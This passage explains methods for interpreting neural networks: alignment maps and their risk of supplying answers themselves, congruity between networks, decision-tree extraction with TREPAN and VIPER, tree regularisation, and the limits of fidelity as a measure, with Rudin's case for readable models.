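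The researchers found such a connection in a real model, Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more general than rotations. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the coordinates. They also proved that rotations alone can produce such a connection under stricter conditions.

The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because a researcher might well expect to find one. The language model Llama 3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to locate a carry in it, but the slightly freer maps succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two coordinates that supposedly held the carry, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random coordinates left it at 99.12% on average. Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those two coordinates. But the same kind of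 map could also use them to change answers by amounts other than 10, which a carry would not do. The model may still store a real carry in a way that these maps can't find.

How a researcher fits the map also affects the risk that the map, rather than the network, supplies the answer. Distributed alignment search trains the map on the answers the algorithm is supposed to give. The risk is lower with DISCOVER, which fits its formula to the network's own vectors.

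### Counting the map's complexity

Another approach is to allow complicated maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice when they trained small classifiers, called probes, to read information from a network's internal states. A powerful probe can learn the task itself, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Some researchers proposed reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and others proposed counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say the debate about probes was never settled, and they see no principled way to weigh accuracy against complexity for alignment maps either.

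Their measurements still suggest that a map's complexity is informative. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer neural map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model itself only started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps of one or two layers reached a perfect match only as training advanced, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. So training changed something relevant, but only the simpler maps could show it. A researcher can therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the original, the score is no evidence of what the network has learned. This check won't expose the invented grammar rule, however, because that rule depends on directions that a trained model really has.

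### Demanding success on new inputs

A map that supplies the answers itself might be expected to fail on inputs it was not trained on. The usual test on held-out examples is too weak to show this. Untrained models scored perfectly on held-out sentences, but those sentences used names that were also in the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed.

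Geiger and colleagues think this kind of test is central to what an explanation is for. They accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever any map connects the two, since the map lets people control the network in the ways the algorithm describes. But they deny that every such claim explains much, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases nobody has tried. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by making two comparisons, the child should also manage pairs of arrows. The explanation would predict this only if arrows went through the same internal comparisons as faces. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models that compare prices, in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether the model would handle variations such as an unfamiliar currency.

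A similar test for an adding network would be to find the carry using one set of digits, then look for it in sums with other digits or in the second column of three-digit sums. Finding it there would be hard to attribute to the map, but failing to find it would be ambiguous, because the network may carry in the first column and do something else in the second.

### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

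All these tests begin with an algorithm that somebody has proposed. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks work in the same way, without saying what that way is. They reason that a network keeps its algorithm if one alters only the parts that play no role in the task. Their method has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by altering such parts.
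2. Measure how closely the internal states of one network can be turned into those of another by a linear transformation.
3. Count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.

If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, and the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is then near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0. For example, if the variant is closer in 12 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.8.

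Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task for which they knew the right answer. A network receives ten numbers and must determine whether they are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for this, four that sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 transformers were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On this task, the method could distinguish strong from weak equivalence, and it gave similar algorithms intermediate scores.

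The researchers also applied the method to the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes do this in one way and GPT-2 models in another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs with one model from each family scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why. If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model in detail and apply what they learn to a larger one that shares its algorithm.

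The method has no trained map that could supply an algorithm, and the variants give each comparison its own standard. But it still makes assumptions. It measures similarity by linear transformations, so it may miss a resemblance between networks that store the same variables in different non-linear ways. For the language models, it also relied on earlier work to identify which parts were irrelevant to the task. A high score doesn't provide a symbolic description of either network, so somebody still has to work out what one of them is doing.

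The experiments on maps suggest that the less freedom a map has, the more a match counts as evidence that the symbolic system works as the network does. A perfect match through an eight-layer neural map is no evidence of how a network works, since untrained models can be matched perfectly this way too. A match through a linear map is better evidence, though the carry in Llama shows that it can mislead. A match that uses the network's own units, as in the exclusive-or tree, is the strongest evidence of the three because the map contributes almost nothing.

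## How much accuracy a readable version gives up

The exact equivalent of a trained network is often too long for anyone to read, so it is usually replaced with a shorter system, such as a small decision tree, that gives the same answer as the network on most inputs. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Fidelity differs from accuracy, the share of inputs on which a model is right, because a tree that copies the network's mistakes still has high fidelity. Fidelity is also a weaker guarantee than approximation to within ε, which limits the error on every input. A tree with 95% fidelity can differ from the network by any amount on the other 5% of inputs.

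### Fitting a tree to the network's answers

One of the best-known methods is TREPAN, which Craven (1996) developed in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. It treats the network as something to question:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record its answers, which replace the correct ones.
2. Find a test that separates the network's answers well, and split the examples with it.
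3. On each new branch, make up more inputs that resemble the real data and would reach that branch, and run the network on them too.
4. Keep splitting the branch where the tree can gain the most fidelity, up to a size limit.
5. Measure fidelity on examples that played no part in building the tree.

TREPAN has an advantage over programs that learn a tree directly from the data because it can also use invented inputs. One of Craven's data sets describes 303 heart patients. After four tests, a branch may have only about 20 patients left, too few to choose the next test reliably. But the network can classify as many invented patients as TREPAN needs. Craven had TREPAN use 10,000 examples to choose each test.

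He allowed up to 31 tests per tree and compared the results with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned from the data. For the telephone faults, TREPAN imitated groups of 20 networks that voted together.

| Task | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding genes in DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% | 9.0 |
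| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 10.7 |
| Placing stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% | 26.2 |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 11.7 |
| Diagnosing telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% | 9.5 |
| Telling a politician's party from votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% | 11.5 |

The TREPAN trees were 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than the networks, while the C4.5 trees were 2.5 to 9.9 points less accurate. Craven chose tasks on which networks beat ordinary trees, so the C4.5 figures probably overstate the accuracy gap between ordinary trees and networks on a typical task.

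Counting tests understates how much there is to read in a TREPAN tree, because a single test can be an M-of-N rule with many conditions. The TREPAN trees for the promoter task contained 105.5 features on average, about nine per test. The C4.5 trees for the same task had seven tests of one feature each.

Craven also found that higher fidelity often required a larger tree. The last few points of fidelity can take many more tests. Suppose a network approves an application if x + y is above 1, where x and y lie between 0 and 1, and each test in the tree can use only one input. A tree that divides x into n equal strips, with one threshold for y in each strip, needs 2n − 1 tests. If all inputs are equally likely, its output differs from the network's in 1/(4n) of cases.

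| Fidelity | Tests |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1 |
| 95% | 9 |
| 99% | 49 |
| 99.9% | 499 |

A single test of the sum x + y would match the network exactly, but tests of weighted sums become hard to read when there are many inputs. A network can also fail to match a tree exactly. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent the sudden jumps in a tree's output, even with infinitely many units.

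A tree can have low fidelity to a network without losing anything important. Craven extracted a tree with four tests from a network that controls whether a lift stops or continues in a simulated ten-storey building. The tree agreed with the network about 90% of the time, and most of the disagreements arose when the network predicted nearly the same result for both actions. Another tree, with five tests, agreed with a currency-trading network only about 80% of the time, but trading on the tree's predictions would have produced a similar profit to trading on the network's over 216 days. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, so a tiny difference could change a predicted rise into a predicted fall.

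### Trees that imitate controllers

A tree that controls a lift or plays a game faces a further problem. One wrong move can lead to a situation the network never got into, for which the tree has no examples. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with a method called VIPER:

1. Let the network play, and fit a tree to its moves.
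2. Let the tree play, and ask the network what it would have done in each situation the tree reached.
3. Add these answers to the data and fit a new tree, giving more weight to situations where the worst move would cost the most.
4. Repeat, and keep the best tree.

The weights matter because agreement can be a poor guide to performance. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a corridor that extends, for example, ten positions to each side of the player's starting point. An exit one position before the left end is worth 33 points, and the right end is worth 32.5. The network walks left and takes the exit. A player that always goes left agrees with the network at ten of the eleven positions it visits but walks past the exit and scores nothing, whereas a player that always goes right agrees at only one position and scores 32.5.

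| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified version of the game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated "half-cheetah" run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Without the weights, a perfect score at Atari Pong required a tree of 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues report scores rather than fidelity because they wanted to replace the network with a controller whose safety a computer could check. A tree with 9,757 nodes may suit that purpose even though nobody could read it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER on the grounds that people cannot work through a deep tree, even though anyone can list the rules behind one action. *Optimal Decision Tree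 Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

Size is still a problem in recent work. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to controllers that receive 50 features. Each tree has about 1,800 tests when paths are limited to 15 tests, and about 4,200 when the limit is 20. The paper calls the most frequently tested features an "interpretable audit trail". The top three, led by the distance to the nearest target, account for 39% of the tests, so even the smaller tree has more than 1,000 tests on other features.

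### Training a network to be easy to imitate

TREPAN and VIPER take the network as they find it, but many different networks can be about equally accurate on the same task, and some of them are easier to imitate. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) therefore steer the training towards these networks with a method called tree regularisation:

1. During training, fit a decision tree to the network's current answers.
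2. Calculate the average number of tests on the path an example takes through this tree.
3. Multiply this average by a chosen constant and add it to the error that the training tries to reduce.

Ordinary training depends on calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the total, and the procedure that fits a tree doesn't provide this. A second, small network therefore learns to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights, and training uses this estimate in place of the actual length.

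Wu and colleagues tested tree regularisation on medical records and speech recordings. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For patients with sepsis, they compared networks that a decision tree could imitate with an average of 2 to 10 tests per prediction. Networks trained with tree regularisation had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the alternatives, which included networks trained with standard penalties on large weights. In one of the HIV tasks, the gain was 0.03 to 0.15 for trees that averaged 10 to 15 tests.

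These AUC figures are for the networks, not the trees. Someone working out a prediction by hand uses the tree, and the trees agreed with their networks in 81% to 93% of cases across eleven medical and speech outcomes.

A sepsis specialist who looked at two of the trees found it sensible that the one for mechanical ventilation tested measures of breathing. The tree for hospital deaths puzzled him because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. This prompted ideas about what the records were missing. But hospital deaths had the lowest fidelity of the eleven outcomes, 81%, so the strange branches may not reflect how the network behaves. Running the network on similar patients would help settle this.

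Some accuracy still depends on complexity. When a network predicted ventilation with an AUC of 0.88, the decision tree that imitated it needed an average path of 60 tests. When Wu and colleagues used the network only to correct the predictions of a simpler statistical model, 28 tests were enough, but a reader then has to understand the simpler model too.

In a follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) accept that in many fields there may be no single small tree that imitates an accurate network well. They propose a separate tree for each of several groups of cases that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care. Each tree can stay small, and a doctor needs only the one for the patient's group, but a regulator checking the whole system has to read them all.

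### When high fidelity misleads

Suppose a bank's network flags 500 of 100,000 payments as possible fraud. The rule "never flag" agrees with the network on the other 99,500, so its fidelity is 99.5%, but it explains none of the flags. A decision tree that reproduces 400 of the flags and wrongly adds 300 others disagrees with the network on 400 payments, so its fidelity is 99.6%. The two figures are almost the same, although only the tree captures anything about how the network picks out payments.

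*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that researchers can also measure fidelity with the F1 score. This combines the share of the network's flags that the tree reproduces (400 of 500) with the share of the tree's flags that match the network's (400 of 700). The tree scores 0.67, and "never flag" scores 0.

The problem also occurs in real data. In *ReShap* (2026), which fits simple models to networks that play Atari games, the networks trained by one method took only a single action throughout the recorded play of Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. A rule to always take that action would have had perfect fidelity on those recordings. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a logistic regression agreed with its Ms. Pac-Man network on 82.9% of moves but played noticeably worse. A decision tree agreed with its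 Road Runner network on only 54.7% of moves but slightly outscored it, so the tree might be a good replacement for the network but would be a poor guide to what the network does.

An imitation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Someone able to run COMPAS could test ProPublica's claim by changing one input and keeping the others fixed, but outsiders can't do this because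 the program is proprietary.

Fidelity on test cases also reveals little about rare inputs. A sample of 20,000 cases has an 82% chance of missing a situation that arises once in 100,000. The tree for simplified Pong had a perfect average score over 50 games, but a logic solver then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not make this mistake, so someone who used the tree to understand the network would have predicted a failure that never happened. A tree can also succeed where the network fails, and someone relying on the tree would then miss a real failure.

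Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, and the solver proved that the fixed tree could never lose. All their checks of this game ran in under five seconds. So a tree that replaces the network may have new faults, but a computer can find them. If the network stays in use, it has to be checked too, because checking the tree does not verify the network.

Unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce fidelity. Craven's decision tree for lift control was built from recordings in which people only travelled down. Its fidelity was 89.4% on new recordings of that kind, and 90.8% and 91.9% on recordings in which people also travelled up.

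### Whether an approximate explanation is worth having

Rudin argues that explanations of this kind "must be wrong" somewhere. If an explanation always agreed with the model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. She therefore wants people to use a readable model from the start when making high-stakes decisions.

This is sound practical advice when the exact equivalent is readable. Someone who has the five-leaf tree for Aytekin's squaring network can discard the network. But an equivalent can agree perfectly with its network and still be unreadable, like the compiled circuit for telling 0 from 1. Rudin's argument therefore applies to explanations meant to be short, which for many networks must contain errors.

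Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. A defender of approximate explanations can answer that a bank with access to both can check the explanation for each applicant. If the network rejects an applicant whom the tree would approve, the bank knows that the tree cannot explain the rejection. If both reject the applicant, the bank can test the tree's reason. For example, if the tree would approve the same applicant with a higher income, the bank can enter that income into the network and see whether the network's decision changes too.

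This can answer questions about one applicant, but it can't verify a claim such as "place of birth never matters", which would require checking every possible applicant. Rudin points out that it also leaves the bank with two models to maintain and debug.

Whether the errors matter depends on what the explanation is for. Craven's lift tree gives an engineer a fair idea of when the network stops, but it would be a bad way to explain a particular stop when both actions were almost equally good. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. People could still use them for a limited purpose, but would be warned not to treat them as descriptions of the network's reasoning.

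### How small is small enough to read

Researchers who build readable trees set very different limits on their size. Rudin cites psychological research that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Craven limited trees to 31 tests. Wu and colleagues considered trees with average paths of up to 25 tests small enough to work through by hand. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) allow at most six tests on a path, because deeper trees usually have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

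These limits also measure different things. A tree with six tests on every path has 63 tests in all, which would fit on one printed page. Wu and colleagues chose path length because it counts the steps in one prediction, and they didn't want to penalise a tree for a few complicated branches that most cases never reach. That makes sense for a doctor with one patient, but, as Lipton pointed out, the whole tree may be much larger than any one path.

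Billa and colleagues measure readability by counting nodes because people's judgements of it are subjective and hard to standardise across different kinds of model. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), which trims decision trees fitted to networks, states that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees easier to interpret than neural controllers. It cites two works for this, but one of them, Lipton's paper, reports no such study.

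*ReShap* did involve readers, who answered four questions using a decision tree. The researchers recorded their answers, how long they took and how much they trusted the tree. In one question, feature 2 was 6187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6892.513. As with Wentworth's V1 to V5, people can answer without knowing what the features are, so a correct answer shows that they can follow a path through the tree, not that they understand the controller. Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because people may trust a clear tree that often disagrees with the network.

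### Where a small model loses little

Rudin doubts that people usually have to give up accuracy for readability. She thinks there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models when the data come as a table of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more.

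COMPAS, her other main example, uses more than 130 factors, but she reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes are just as accurate. A model with fewer inputs also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error.

Billa and colleagues' comparison helps to show which kinds of data suit a short model. They tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets in table form. In the 137 that required predicting a number, the most accurate methods were explainable boosting machines, which mainly add up one curve per feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. The difference between these two was not statistically significant, so a single formula could compete with a more flexible model. The results depended on the data:

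| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| One feature closely tracks the number to be predicted | All methods perform similarly |
| The relationship is close to linear | Trees do worse than linear models |
| The relationship is far from linear | Linear models do badly, and symbolic regression does very well |
| There are few examples | Symbolic regression does very well |
| There are many examples | Symbolic regression falls behind other methods |

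The last result surprised Billa and colleagues, and giving the search more time didn't help. They noticed that the formulas stayed very short even with plenty of data, and they think the method's preference for short ones kept it from capturing finer patterns. If so, keeping formulas short sacrifices more accuracy when there is enough data to learn those patterns.

The other 79 data sets required a yes-or-no answer, and most methods performed about equally well on them. Measurable properties of the data, such as the number of features or the balance between the two answers, did not reliably predict which method would do best. A program that searches for the smallest accurate tree produced trees that were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate. The search took about 100 times as long as fitting an ordinary tree, which may be worthwhile for a tree that people will use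 for years.

Billa and colleagues compared interpretable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure how much accuracy any of them loses against a neural network. They also used only tabular data, where the columns usually mean something to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. She still thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy. Wu and colleagues leave for future work inputs that mean little on their own, such as pixels.
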